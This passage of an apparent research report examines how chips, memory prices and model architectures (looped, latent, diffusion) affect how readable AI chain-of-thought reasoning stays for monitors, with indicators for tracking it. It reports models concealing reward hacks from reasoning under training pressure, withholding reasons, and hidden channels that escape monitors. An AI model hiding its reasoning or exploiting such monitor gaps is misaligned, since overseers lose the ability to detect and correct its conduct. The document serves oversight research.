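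Comparing models from one family removes some of those differences. The three Qwen3.5 models, from smallest to largest in total size, score 69.4, 76.9 and 79.3 per cent. But the larger models are more capable as well as deeper, and a very small model may be poor at explaining what it is doing. The result is also in tension with the original MonitorBench study, which found that more capable models tended to be less monitorable. Seven models are too few to settle the question, and comparisons between finished products will probably never isolate the effect of depth. Isolating it would require models trained on the same data in the same way, with only the depth different.

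Some evidence points against looped models. Wang and colleagues cite a September experiment by Nick Kuhn and two others, which found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in the setting they tested. Wang and colleagues also tried Huginn, which can reach a much greater effective depth than Nanbeige but is a base model that wasn't trained to reason. It seldom made meaningful use of the clues and did not reliably follow the instructions, so its scores would have meant little.

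### When the reasoning is in vectors

Latent chains of thought depart much further from ordinary transformers than two or four loops do. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) tested whether monitoring fails on them. It compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that answered immediately, wrote out their reasoning, or reasoned in a few vectors. The two latent methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, teach a model to reproduce in vectors what it first learned to do in text. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder that turns each vector back into a written step.

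The models answered grade-school mathematics problems and common-sense questions, with and without a hint from the user. The monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the answer. The hint was always correct, because a model that repeats a wrong hint is easy to catch from its answer alone. At first the latent models used hints poorly in mathematics, and CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 30.7 per cent when the hint gave it the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further to use hints, after which CODI got 94.5 per cent right with a hint and still got 54.4 per cent right without one.

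The monitor that worked most consistently was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it answers. It did well on both kinds of question and for every way of reasoning. The hint's influence was evidently detectable in the activations whether or not the model wrote anything down.

Written reasoning helped monitors most in mathematics. A model might write "1200/20 = 55" and then answer 60 because the hint gave that number. A monitor that reads the text can spot the mismatch, and such monitors did about as well as the probe. Without written steps, a text monitor can read only the answer. Turning the latent vectors back into text and training a monitor on the result closed the gap in mathematics, but not for common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Monitors also did worse on unfamiliar common-sense questions than on unfamiliar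 mathematics.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that in their setup, monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is in text. That weakens the assumption that oversight requires written reasoning, but it does not show that developers could safely give up text. The latent chains were short and the models had learned them from written solutions, so their vectors may be unusually easy to decode. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, which the team could produce because they knew where they had put the hints. A developer looking for an unknown kind of misconduct would not have such labels. Anyone without access to the activations, such as a customer or an outside investigator, would lose the most useful source of evidence.

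### Better prediction and silent reasoning

Better pretraining may explain much of the rise in what models can do without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability), without any change in architecture. OpenAI found that lower perplexity in a base model, meaning a model that has had no training beyond pretraining, goes with better no-CoT reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence in December and found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the finished models.

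A plausible reason for the link is that written text is full of conclusions given without their working. To predict the next word after "the total comes to", a model has to do the sum inside one forward pass. Anything that makes a model better at predicting such text is likely to make it better at unwritten reasoning. That would include widening the model, adding training data, or training for longer, none of which requires more layers.

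If a model's need to write out its reasoning depends on how well it predicts, that need will shrink as pretraining improves, and faster or cheaper chips will contribute by making more pretraining possible. Ordinary transformers would then lose some of their readable reasoning over time, even if their design and the kinds of computation that chips favor stayed the same. This is a problem for the idea that the transformer's limited depth protects oversight. Depth limits the number of sequential steps between two tokens, but a better-trained model can solve more problems within that limit.

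The effects of architecture and perplexity are hard to separate, however, because new architectures are usually designed to improve perplexity. LOOM, for instance, reached a lower perplexity with five loops than without any. If a developer adopted such a design and its model became better at silent reasoning, an analyst could correctly attribute the improvement to either the lower perplexity or the loops that produced it. Architecture may also affect silent reasoning independently of perplexity. draganover says that changes such as looping can raise no-CoT capability further, and OpenAI lists "some architectural changes" and lower perplexity as separate causes of the increase.

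### What training does on a fixed architecture

Training can greatly change monitorability while the architecture stays the same. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Google looked back at a small, non-production training run in which the scoring process had access to the model's chain of thought. The share of reward hacks (solutions that exploit a flaw in the scoring) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Signs of hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

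Training can also make a chain of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a post-training method that encourages a chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. In models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because of pressure to keep it short or pressure from a monitor, the method restored much of what had been lost. It also improved monitoring of models that had not been degraded, on three sets of tests.

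Evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning is mixed. In March, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning made models' reasoning harder to control. The controllability score of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can each increase controllability, though OpenAI's researchers did not say that they always do. Both findings may hold if the effect depends on the mix of tasks. Training on mathematics alone does not reward a model for following instructions about how it reasons, whereas commercial training covers many tasks, including conversations that reward following instructions.

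Capability alone does not explain controllability. Larger models were more controllable in OpenAI's March tests, although the gain tapered off at the largest sizes. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before the benchmark existed, controlled its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026. Several newer models were more capable by then, so something in how Google trained or built Gemini must have made the difference.

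Not every kind of control over reasoning is bad for oversight. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared controllability and monitorability scores across twelve models. Models that were good at leaving things out of their reasoning often had lower monitorability, while those that were good at adding something, such as a number before each sentence, or at changing the style tended to have higher monitorability. A single controllability score combines these abilities, so a rise in it is weaker evidence of reduced monitorability than it appears. For Astra, the direct finding that its reasoning contains less incriminating information is more worrying.

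### Whether Astra's decline depended on architecture

Jakub Pachocki has maintained since the dispute over Astra that the loss of monitorability does not depend on architecture. He was a senior author of OpenAI's November study and, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, gives three causes for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary they try to keep around the chain of thought. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, improved pretraining has made them much smarter even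 when they write no reasoning.

The public evidence supports the first two causes reasonably well. Google's experiment shows that supervising reasoning directly can make it less revealing, so supervision that spills over from nearby text could plausibly have some of the same effect. Astra's much higher controllability is consistent with the second cause, and OpenAI's November study found that training can raise controllability. The Ouro results suggest that architecture may raise it too, since extra depth alone seemed to help a small model comply with an instruction to withhold its reasons.

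The claim is weakest on pretraining. The Stack reports that the loss of monitorability in Astra correlates with its ability to do tasks without writing out the steps. OpenAI researchers later found that some changes in architecture raise that ability. If Astra's design includes such a change, architecture would have contributed to the decline by raising this ability, an effect that Pachocki describes as better pretraining. His explanation and the architectural one therefore conflict less than the argument in September suggested.

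Pachocki's figure for depth supports his case. Astra's no-CoT result, in student minutes, is nearly seven times that of earlier models, while OpenAI says Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Student minutes don't measure sequential steps, and a small increase in depth could in principle make a whole class of problems solvable. Still, so modest a change in depth seems unlikely to be the main cause of such a large jump. Better use of each layer, or problems that were already in Astra's training data, would explain more of it.

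The decline would probably have happened without a change of architecture, though perhaps more slowly. That is enough to support the weaker form of Pachocki's statement. Supporting the stronger claim, that Astra's architecture played no part, would require comparing two large models trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with the new design and one without. Matching the models on perplexity instead would give the wrong answer, because it would remove any effect the architecture had through better prediction.

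## Hardware changes that could favour or remove readable reasoning

A change in chips or their prices can affect monitorability by changing which design is cheapest to run. It is often hard to guess whether a given change will help or hurt monitorability. The memory shortage of 2026, for example, favours looped models, but it also favours hybrid models that make long written reasoning cheaper.

### When loops cost less than text

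A model can put more work into an answer by writing more tokens or by doing more hidden computation for each one. Suppose an ordinary model solves a problem with n written tokens, and a looped model solves it with m tokens at r loops each. Let a be the cost of the arithmetic in one pass through the layers. Let b be the memory cost of one token, which covers its share of fetching the weights and the space that its keys and values occupy. If extra loops add arithmetic but no memory cost, the looped model is cheaper when

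m(ra + b) < n(a + b)

The table compares 1,000 ordinary tokens with 500 tokens at four loops each.

| Arithmetic cost (a) | Memory cost (b) | 1,000 ordinary tokens | 500 tokens at four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 2 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

Reasoning in text is cheaper when memory and arithmetic cost the same, and reasoning in loops is cheaper when memory costs four times as much as arithmetic. The two methods cost the same when b/a, the ratio of memory cost to arithmetic cost, is (mr − n)/(n − m), which is 2 in this example.

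The result depends heavily on the assumption that loops add no memory cost. On an H100, a looped model serving a single user must fetch its weights again for every loop. If each loop also stores its own keys and values, the looped model costs mr(a + b). The prices then cancel out of the comparison, and looping is cheaper only when mr is less than n. In the example, the looped model makes 2,000 passes and the ordinary one makes 1,000, so text is cheaper whatever the prices are.

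In a data centre, each fetch of the weights serves many users, so b consists mostly of keys and values. Loops that share one set of keys and values avoid storing a separate set for each loop. Expensive memory therefore favours this sharing, which also removes the limit on hidden depth.

A similar comparison applies to time. On hardware where memory is so slow that four loops take no longer than one, such as the FPGA that Lin and colleagues used, a looped model would be faster than a single-loop model if it wrote even one fewer token.

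The formula also assumes that loops shorten the text, but there is little evidence for that. When the Illinois researchers doubled the loops of the smaller Ouro model, its chains of thought became longer. If m is larger than n, no change in prices can make looping cheaper. However, Ouro normally runs four loops, and a developer could train a model to use extra loops to write less.

### Costly memory beside cheap arithmetic

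Memory became much more expensive in 2026. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* gives figures from the research firm Counterpoint for DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and AI chips. Third-quarter revenue was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, although manufacturers shipped only about 4 per cent more bits. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

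AI chips hold weights, keys and values in high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM stacked close to the processor. Counterpoint expects the newest generation, HBM4, to approach $4 per gigabit. Standard attention needs 512 megabytes per layer for a text of about 32,000 tokens, which at that price would take up $16 worth of memory while the conversation is active. The modern recurrent layer in the same comparison would take up about 3 cents' worth.

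Expensive memory raises the cost of long written reasoning, because a transformer stores data for every token. Hybrid models are the most direct response, and they are fairly safe for oversight because their linear layers add only moderate hidden depth. Expensive memory also favours looped models, because they store fewer weights. One looped model may already be in wide use, if the reports about Astra that Kahn covered are right.

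Data centres have a stronger reason to reduce the memory used for conversations than the memory used for weights. At $4 per gigabit and two bytes per weight, the memory for a trillion weights costs $64,000. Halving it would save $32,000 per copy of the model, which is a small sum when thousands of people share that copy. But the memory that stores the keys and values for conversations grows with every user and every token.

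The largest buyers also have some protection from rising prices. The market research firm TrendForce says several American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements that limit price increases. It still expected contract prices for server memory to rise by 13–18 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. Gerry Chen, who runs the memory maker Team Group, told investors in November that the worst would continue until mid-2027 and that supply would not match demand before the second half of 2028. According to Herbst, SK Hynix, one of the three largest suppliers, expects the shortage to last until 2030. Both companies profit from high prices. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that price growth slowed sharply in the fourth quarter, although industry sources expected supply from the leading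 manufacturers to shrink by 30–50 per cent over the next two to three quarters.

Memory prices could also fall again. New factories should reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) identifies later overcapacity as a risk. Cheaper memory would favour reasoning in text, but a developer that had already organised its training around loops might keep them.

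### Chips built for fast generation

Some chips hold a model's weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself. Cerebras and Groq both design chips around it. Manish KL (2026) argues in *The Memory Bottleneck* that the difference between SRAM and DRAM largely determines how quickly a model can respond.

Customers have shown that they will pay for speed. *ultra high interactivity on nvidia* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, August 2026) reported that premium "fast modes" could bring higher profit margins, and that OpenAI and other leading laboratories were therefore evaluating Cerebras systems and NVIDIA's Groq chips. GPUs remain very good at serving many users at moderate speed but are less suited to the fastest responses.

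If on-chip memory delivered weights 100 times faster than an H100's main memory, the table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights from the earlier examples would take 0.4 microseconds to fetch instead of 40. If fetching weights accounts for nearly all the delay, a chain of thought that took 100 seconds would then take about one. Developers would have less reason to shorten written reasoning, because users would wait much less for it.

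Loops help less on a chip that holds all the weights in equally fast memory, because there is little waiting time for them to fill. Each loop takes as long as a full pass, so four loops per token would save time only if they cut the text the model writes by more than three-quarters.

Looping does keep one advantage. On-chip memory is small, and a model with fewer weights needs fewer chips.

The larger risk to readable reasoning is that fast memory also makes sequential training less wasteful. With memory 100 times faster, the recurrent layer in the earlier example would still have to process its 4,096 tokens in order, but it would take 1.6 milliseconds instead of 164, and the arithmetic units would be busy about a third of the time instead of 0.3 per cent.

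Shan and colleagues describe these chips as systems for serving finished models. The chips could also be used for training through reinforcement learning, since much of that process consists of generating text. Developers might first use the chips for longer written reasoning and later find that the chips also remove much of the penalty for reasoning in vectors.

### Phones and laptops with one user

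A phone or laptop usually serves one person, so it cannot batch many users' requests. It also has little memory to spare. Herbst expects some manufacturers to respond to the memory shortage by selling devices with less memory at the same price.

Looped models suit these devices if the models still work after compression. Phones often compress a model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and looping makes the resulting errors somewhat worse. In the largest models that Zeitoun and colleagues tested, compression raised perplexity by 0.11 for the ordinary transformer, 0.29 for the simple looped model and 0.10 for Hyperloop.

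Small models are often trained for longer, and Hyperloop's advantage may disappear when they are. When the smallest Hyperloop model and the ordinary model it was compared with were trained on eight times as much text, the ordinary model did slightly better, scoring 12.15 against 12.19 (lower is better). Either way, using looped models like these on phones would not give a model more room for hidden reasoning, because they have the same effective depth as the ordinary models they would replace.

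Text diffusion models also suit a device with one user, because they use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes such a model as generating 256 tokens at once for one person, instead of one token each for 256 people.

### DiffusionGemma

Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental text diffusion model with public weights, in June 2026. Its developers converted it from Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts transformer that has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion for each token. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the conversion took less than 10 per cent of the tokens used to train the original. A developer can therefore try text diffusion without paying to train a model from scratch.

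#### How it writes

The model first reads the prompt and stores its keys and values, as an ordinary transformer would. The software then fills a "canvas" with 256 random tokens. In each step, the model predicts the token for every position at once, and each position can draw on the positions after it as well as before it. The software keeps the tokens the model predicts with high confidence and replaces the others with random ones. The model can revise an earlier choice if a later change makes it less likely.

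The process stops when the predictions settle, usually after about 12 steps, or at a limit of 48. The software then adds the finished canvas to the text and starts another. It therefore produces the canvases of a long answer in sequence, but not the text within each canvas.

#### Why it suits one user

A step that handles a canvas of 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as an ordinary step that handles one token. It takes longer partly because the chip has to fetch the weights of many more experts. One token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, while a canvas uses about 84.

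The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* estimates the model's speedup over Gemma 4 by dividing the average number of tokens finished per step (19.74) by the slowdown of each step (3.2), which gives 6.2. The measured speedup was 7.1, because a fixed delay of about a millisecond per step slows Gemma 4's shorter steps proportionally more.

The next table compares the models on one H100 with a single user. DiffusionGemma can also generate one token at a time, which helps show how much of the loss comes from generating tokens in parallel. The Gemma 4 figures include the effect of a technique that drafts a few tokens ahead.

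| | DiffusionGemma, in parallel | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics (%) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Average tokens written | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |

The loss in mathematics is large, but most of it disappears when the same model generates text in order. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) recommends the ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

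The speedup also depends on the chip having spare arithmetic capacity. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions to finish about 20 tokens, so each finished token requires about 13 times as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model. With one user, the chip does this extra work in time it would otherwise spend idle, but with many users the work takes capacity needed for other requests. Each canvas sends about 16 tokens to each expert on average, so about 19 canvases at once would give every expert the 300 tokens it needs to keep an H100 busy.

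That rough estimate fits the measurements, in which ordinary generation began to produce more total tokens at around 32 simultaneous requests. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag therefore say that DiffusionGemma can cost more to run in a busy cloud service.

The crossover could move, partly because Google had not optimised the software for larger batches. An ordinary model also reads all its stored keys and values for every token, while DiffusionGemma reads them once for about 20 tokens. This saving matters most for AI agents, which work with long texts, so slow or expensive memory could make diffusion more attractive even in data centres.

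Some personal devices lack spare computing power. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag warn that Apple's laptop chips may gain less because they have less computing power relative to their memory bandwidth. NVIDIA reports up to 150 tokens per second on its DGX Spark desktop computer, compared with 1,000 on an H100. Even in compressed form, DiffusionGemma needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, more than a typical smartphone has.

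#### How deep its hidden reasoning can go

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, measured the model's opaque serial depth, which depends on what counts as readable. Between steps, DiffusionGemma passes on the 256 tokens of the canvas and a vector for each position. Each vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token at that position. If the model gives "red" a probability of 60 per cent and "blue" 40 per cent, the vector mixes the two in those proportions.

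| Model | Readable points | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Every token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Every step | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Finished canvases only | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The factor of 28.6 assumes all 48 steps. At the more usual 12 to 16, it would be between seven and ten.

To test whether the vectors could hide information, Engels and colleagues kept the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent and made all the others equally likely. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming, so those scores did not depend on whatever the discarded part contained.

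They then used 800 prompts from real conversations to check what the remaining tokens were. More than 85 per cent matched or resembled a token in the final text no more than ten positions away. Most of the information passing between steps was therefore guesses about the final text, but the other tokens had no such explanation.

These results support the lower figure for DiffusionGemma as it stands, but a monitor may need the intermediate steps as well as the finished text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so the finished text did not show the digit it had used.

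In another test, the model had to count the square numbers between 400 and 800 and give its answer before its reasoning. It first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A customer who receives only the finished text would assume that the model wrote 8 before the reasoning. Someone with a record of each step could see the real order.

DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4 in a set of tests that OpenAI designed, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor. This may be partly because its answers were long enough to cover many canvases, and the model still reasons in order from one canvas to the next.

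Engels and colleagues caution that the finding depends on how Google built and trained this model. Averaging the vectors of real tokens pushes the hidden channel towards words. A different channel, or much more reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, could make the intermediate states harder to read. The depth would then be closer to the higher figure, even if the hardware and the number of steps stayed the same.

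#### Adding loops to diffusion

Developers of diffusion models still have an incentive to loop layers. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model with 170 million parameters and 12 layers, repeating two of the early layers up to 12 times in each step. With up to 3.3 times less training computation, it matched the prediction error of an ordinary diffusion model. It kept improving when run with 24 loops, twice the maximum in training.

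Using 24 loops raises the effective depth of a step from 12 layers to 58. Only tokens and blanks pass between steps in this design, so the loops deepen each step but don't connect its hidden reasoning to the next step's. If loops were added to a model with an unreadable channel between steps, the hidden depth from the loops and the channel would multiply.

### Chips fixed to the transformer

A chip that runs only one kind of model can leave out the circuitry that makes a GPU flexible. The start-up Etched designs chips for transformers alone, and another start-up, Taalas, builds the weights of a particular model into the circuits. If such chips made ordinary transformers much cheaper to run than anything else, developers would have a strong reason to keep using them.

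How far this would protect readable reasoning depends on which parts the chip fixes. Looped models and DiffusionGemma are also transformers, with the same attention and feed-forward layers, and differ from ordinary ones mainly in what happens between passes. A chip that speeds up those layers but lets software decide where the output goes could run a looped model as easily as an ordinary one. The chip would protect written reasoning only if it made it hard to send anything except a chosen token back to the first layer.

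If a model's weights were built into a chip, the chip's owner could not retrain the model, so tests of its monitorability would remain valid for as long as the chip was in use. But the model would soon fall behind newer ones, and the reasoning of the most capable systems matters most for oversight.

Fixed chips would constrain training less. A laboratory could develop a new architecture on GPUs and have its own chip made once the design was settled. Yazdanbakhsh warns that chips built for the transformers of 2020 may not suit those of 2025. That risk discourages companies from fixing too much of a design in hardware.

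### In-memory and neuromorphic computing

In-memory computing performs multiplications inside the memory that stores the weights, which avoids most of the time and energy needed to fetch them. Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of nerve cells. Their units keep an internal state, exchange brief pulses and do little work when nothing changes.

Both should suit models that update a state one step at a time, because neither needs large batches to be efficient, so they would weaken the preference for parallel designs that has helped keep reasoning in text. As with SRAM, each step would still have to wait for the previous one, so training on long texts would remain slow unless the chips were also much faster at each step.

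Imprecise hardware might favour written tokens. Some in-memory designs represent numbers as noisy electrical quantities, such as currents. In a long chain of vectors, the small errors from this noise can build up. Choosing a token usually removes them, because a slightly wrong vector still leads to the same word. Whether this would matter in practice depends on how well a model could learn to tolerate the noise.

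Of the changes considered here, these are the furthest from affecting leading models. They would need new chips, software and training methods, and they would have to compete with GPUs, which already have software and training methods.

### Whether hardware is an outside cause

Chip makers design for models that are already successful, so hardware may be more a result of architectural choices than a cause of them. Suppliers can also respond quickly to new models. For example, Google worked with NVIDIA before releasing DiffusionGemma, an experimental model, so that it would run well on several kinds of GPU and in a 4-bit format.

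In 2025, Yazdanbakhsh named text diffusion as one approach that specialised hardware might lead researchers to neglect. A year later, DiffusionGemma ran fast on the H100, a chip with circuitry made for transformers, because it is also a transformer and processes many tokens at once. The H100 is fast at matrix multiplication on large batches, which helps a much broader range of models than those that write in order.

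The objection is strongest over periods longer than the two to three years it takes to develop a chip. A large company that wanted its models to reason in vectors could order hardware for that, and Google already designs its own TPUs. Over shorter periods, developers have to work with the chips they can buy. Since model designs can change within months, several generations of models may adapt to a single generation of chips. During that time hardware acts as an outside cause, even if earlier models influenced its design.

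Memory prices are harder to explain as a choice that favours the transformer, since no single laboratory sets them. They have risen largely because AI systems need so much memory. TechRadar quotes Counterpoint's Brady Wang as saying that AI agents are driving demand for conventional DRAM. Most of those agents run on transformers, which add to the demand by storing keys and values. The transformer's success has thus helped to raise the price of memory, which gives developers a reason to change the transformer so that it uses less.

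Feedback between models and chips can therefore protect the present design or undermine it. It also means that a developer with enough money and a few years could remove the hardware barrier to hidden reasoning, so that barrier cannot be relied on to last.

| Hardware change | What becomes cheaper | Designs that gain | Effect on readable reasoning | How near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly memory beside cheap arithmetic | Arithmetic, relative to storing weights and text | Hybrids and looped models, especially loops that share keys and values | Mixed: hybrids make long text cheaper, while shared storage allows longer hidden chains | Already here, with the shortage likely to last into 2028 |
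| Chips for fast generation | Steps that must run in order | Ordinary models with long chains of thought, recurrent networks and latent reasoning | More text at first, but a weaker barrier to reasoning in vectors | On sale, with OpenAI evaluating them in August 2026 |
| Devices with one user | Work on many tokens at once, if the device has spare arithmetic | Text diffusion, and small looped models where memory is short | Shorter text in a less natural order, still readable if the steps are | DiffusionGemma since June 2026, though it is too large for most phones |
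| Chips fixed to the transformer | Standard transformer layers | Today's models, and possibly looped and diffusion versions | Preserved only if the chip also fixes what passes between steps | In development at start-ups, at two to three years per design |
| In-memory and neuromorphic chips | Fetching weights and updating a stored state | Recurrent networks | Probably less need for text, unless noise makes long hidden chains unreliable | Furthest away |

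## How to track hardware and architecture changes

To estimate how long readable reasoning will last, observers can track chip specifications, the architectures of new models, or the behaviour of finished models. Chip specifications are public long before they affect a leading model, but the same change in chips can push developers toward or away from readable reasoning. Tests of finished models measure monitorability much more directly, but by then the developer has already paid for the training. Architectural details are an earlier sign than tests and a more direct one than chip specifications, but developers keep them mostly secret for the leading models.

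The table runs from the earliest warning to the latest. The warning times are rough estimates.

| Indicator | Where to find it | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth and memory per unit of arithmetic | Chip makers' specifications, Epoch AI's database of AI chips | One to three years |
| Memory prices | TrendForce's contract prices and forecasts | Months to two years |
| Chips that laboratories buy | Company announcements and financial filings, Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales | Months to two years |
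| Loop counts and depth of open-weight models | Configuration files and technical papers | Up to two years, if leading laboratories follow public research |
| NLS depth | Anyone can calculate it for open models, but only the developer can for secret ones | Before training starts, if the developer reports it |
| No-CoT capability, controllability and monitorability | Developers' system cards, the AI Security Institute's reports | At release, or shortly before |

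### Bandwidth, memory prices and chip purchases

The most useful number for a new chip is its break-even value, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. A rise tends to favour designs that do more hidden work on each token, while a sharp fall weakens the barrier to reasoning in vectors. A fair comparison uses the same number format for every chip and the speed for dense matrices. Break-even values have stayed close to 300 since the H100. Another chip near 300 would change little, but one at 600 or 30 would change which designs are cheap to run.

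Memory capacity needs a separate check. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 both came with 80 gigabytes, but the H100 does about three times as much arithmetic per second. The ratio of memory to arithmetic speed therefore fell from 0.26 to 0.08 gigabytes per trillion operations per second.

The useful measure of memory prices is their ratio to the cost of arithmetic, because the choice between text and loops doesn't change when both rise together.

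A laboratory's chip purchases show which specifications it cares about. The clearest warning would be a laboratory buying chips with very fast on-chip memory and using them for training as well as serving customers. Outsiders can often learn how many chips a company has ordered, but seldom what it uses them for.

None of these indicators can rule out a change of architecture on existing chips, such as a switch to looping.

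### Loop counts in open-weight models

Developers who release a model's weights usually also publish a configuration file that lists the number of layers and the length of the vectors. This file and the technical paper are normally enough to work out the effective depth. Two other details matter more than the loop count, because either can remove the limit on hidden depth: whether the loops share stored keys and values, and whether a vector passes from one token to the next.

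Looping became competitive with ordinary training even as the loop count fell from Huginn to Ouro to Loopie. Someone tracking only loop counts might have wrongly concluded that looping was declining.

### NLS depth

Opaque serial depth gives a single number for all these designs, but it depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research settled that question with a fixed rule. Their version, NLS depth, is short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". It treats a point in the computation as readable if it meets three conditions:

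1. The model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
2. The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a known purpose.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

The three conditions also imply that training must not send error signals back through the chosen tokens. A computation has an NLS depth of at most D if some circuit can carry it out with at most D steps on any path between readable points. Each step can combine two 32-bit numbers into one in any way, and the circuit can have at most 10²⁶ steps in total.

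For an ordinary transformer, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the length of the text. The brackets mean rounding up, and the logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs.

Suppose a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers processes a text of 32,768 tokens. Each layer adds 4 × 13 + 15 + 17 = 84 steps to the depth. If the model repeats the whole stack of layers, the depth grows in proportion to the number of loops.

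| Design | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 × 84 | 5,040 |
| 30 layers, run twice | 2 × 30 × 84 | 5,040 |
| 60 layers, run four times | 4 × 60 × 84 | 20,160 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 reasoning steps in vectors | 1,000 × 60 × 84 | 5,040,000 |

The model with four loops would set a record, since Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000.

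Depth has grown slowly in ordinary transformers. In open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers split it in the usual way between larger models and more data, depth should rise by about 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years. A developer who doubles depth by looping gets that increase at once instead of over several years.

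#### Why it is available before training

NLS depth depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the way the developer plans to run the model, so a laboratory can calculate it before training the model. Prompting, ordinary reinforcement learning and training on another model's outputs do not change it. A behavioural test needs a trained model, and training may change the result.

NLS depth gives an early answer, but it doesn't capture how training changes the text. It stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, or if pretraining improves. A model with low NLS depth might also learn to hide messages in its text by imitating a model with high NLS depth, so Sheffield and colleagues want developers to disclose when they train on outputs from such models.

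Another gap is in tracking groups of AI agents. If agents that already reason in vectors began exchanging vectors instead of text, the depth might rise only slightly, but people could no longer read their messages. Sheffield and colleagues propose tracking the total arithmetic done by any group of models that communicate without readable text.

The rule can also exaggerate a model's depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, runs two long normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200, but works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could not carry hidden reasoning. DiffusionGemma is a more debatable case. The vectors it passes between steps fail the second condition, so the model counts as deep, although Engels and colleagues could mostly interpret those vectors.

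Different ways of counting also give different totals. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 steps by hand, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 because their rules allow less work in each step. A single figure from a company would therefore mean little on its own. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, with both measured the same way.

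### What each behavioural test would miss

**No-CoT tests** would not show whether a model skips written reasoning when it is free to use it. The results also depend on how testers draw out the model's ability. A model told to answer at once might perform below its ability, while extra training for the test could give it new skills. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing the gain in ability without written reasoning with the gain in overall ability. If the first is larger than usual relative to the second, the cause is more likely to be a change in architecture or training than general progress.

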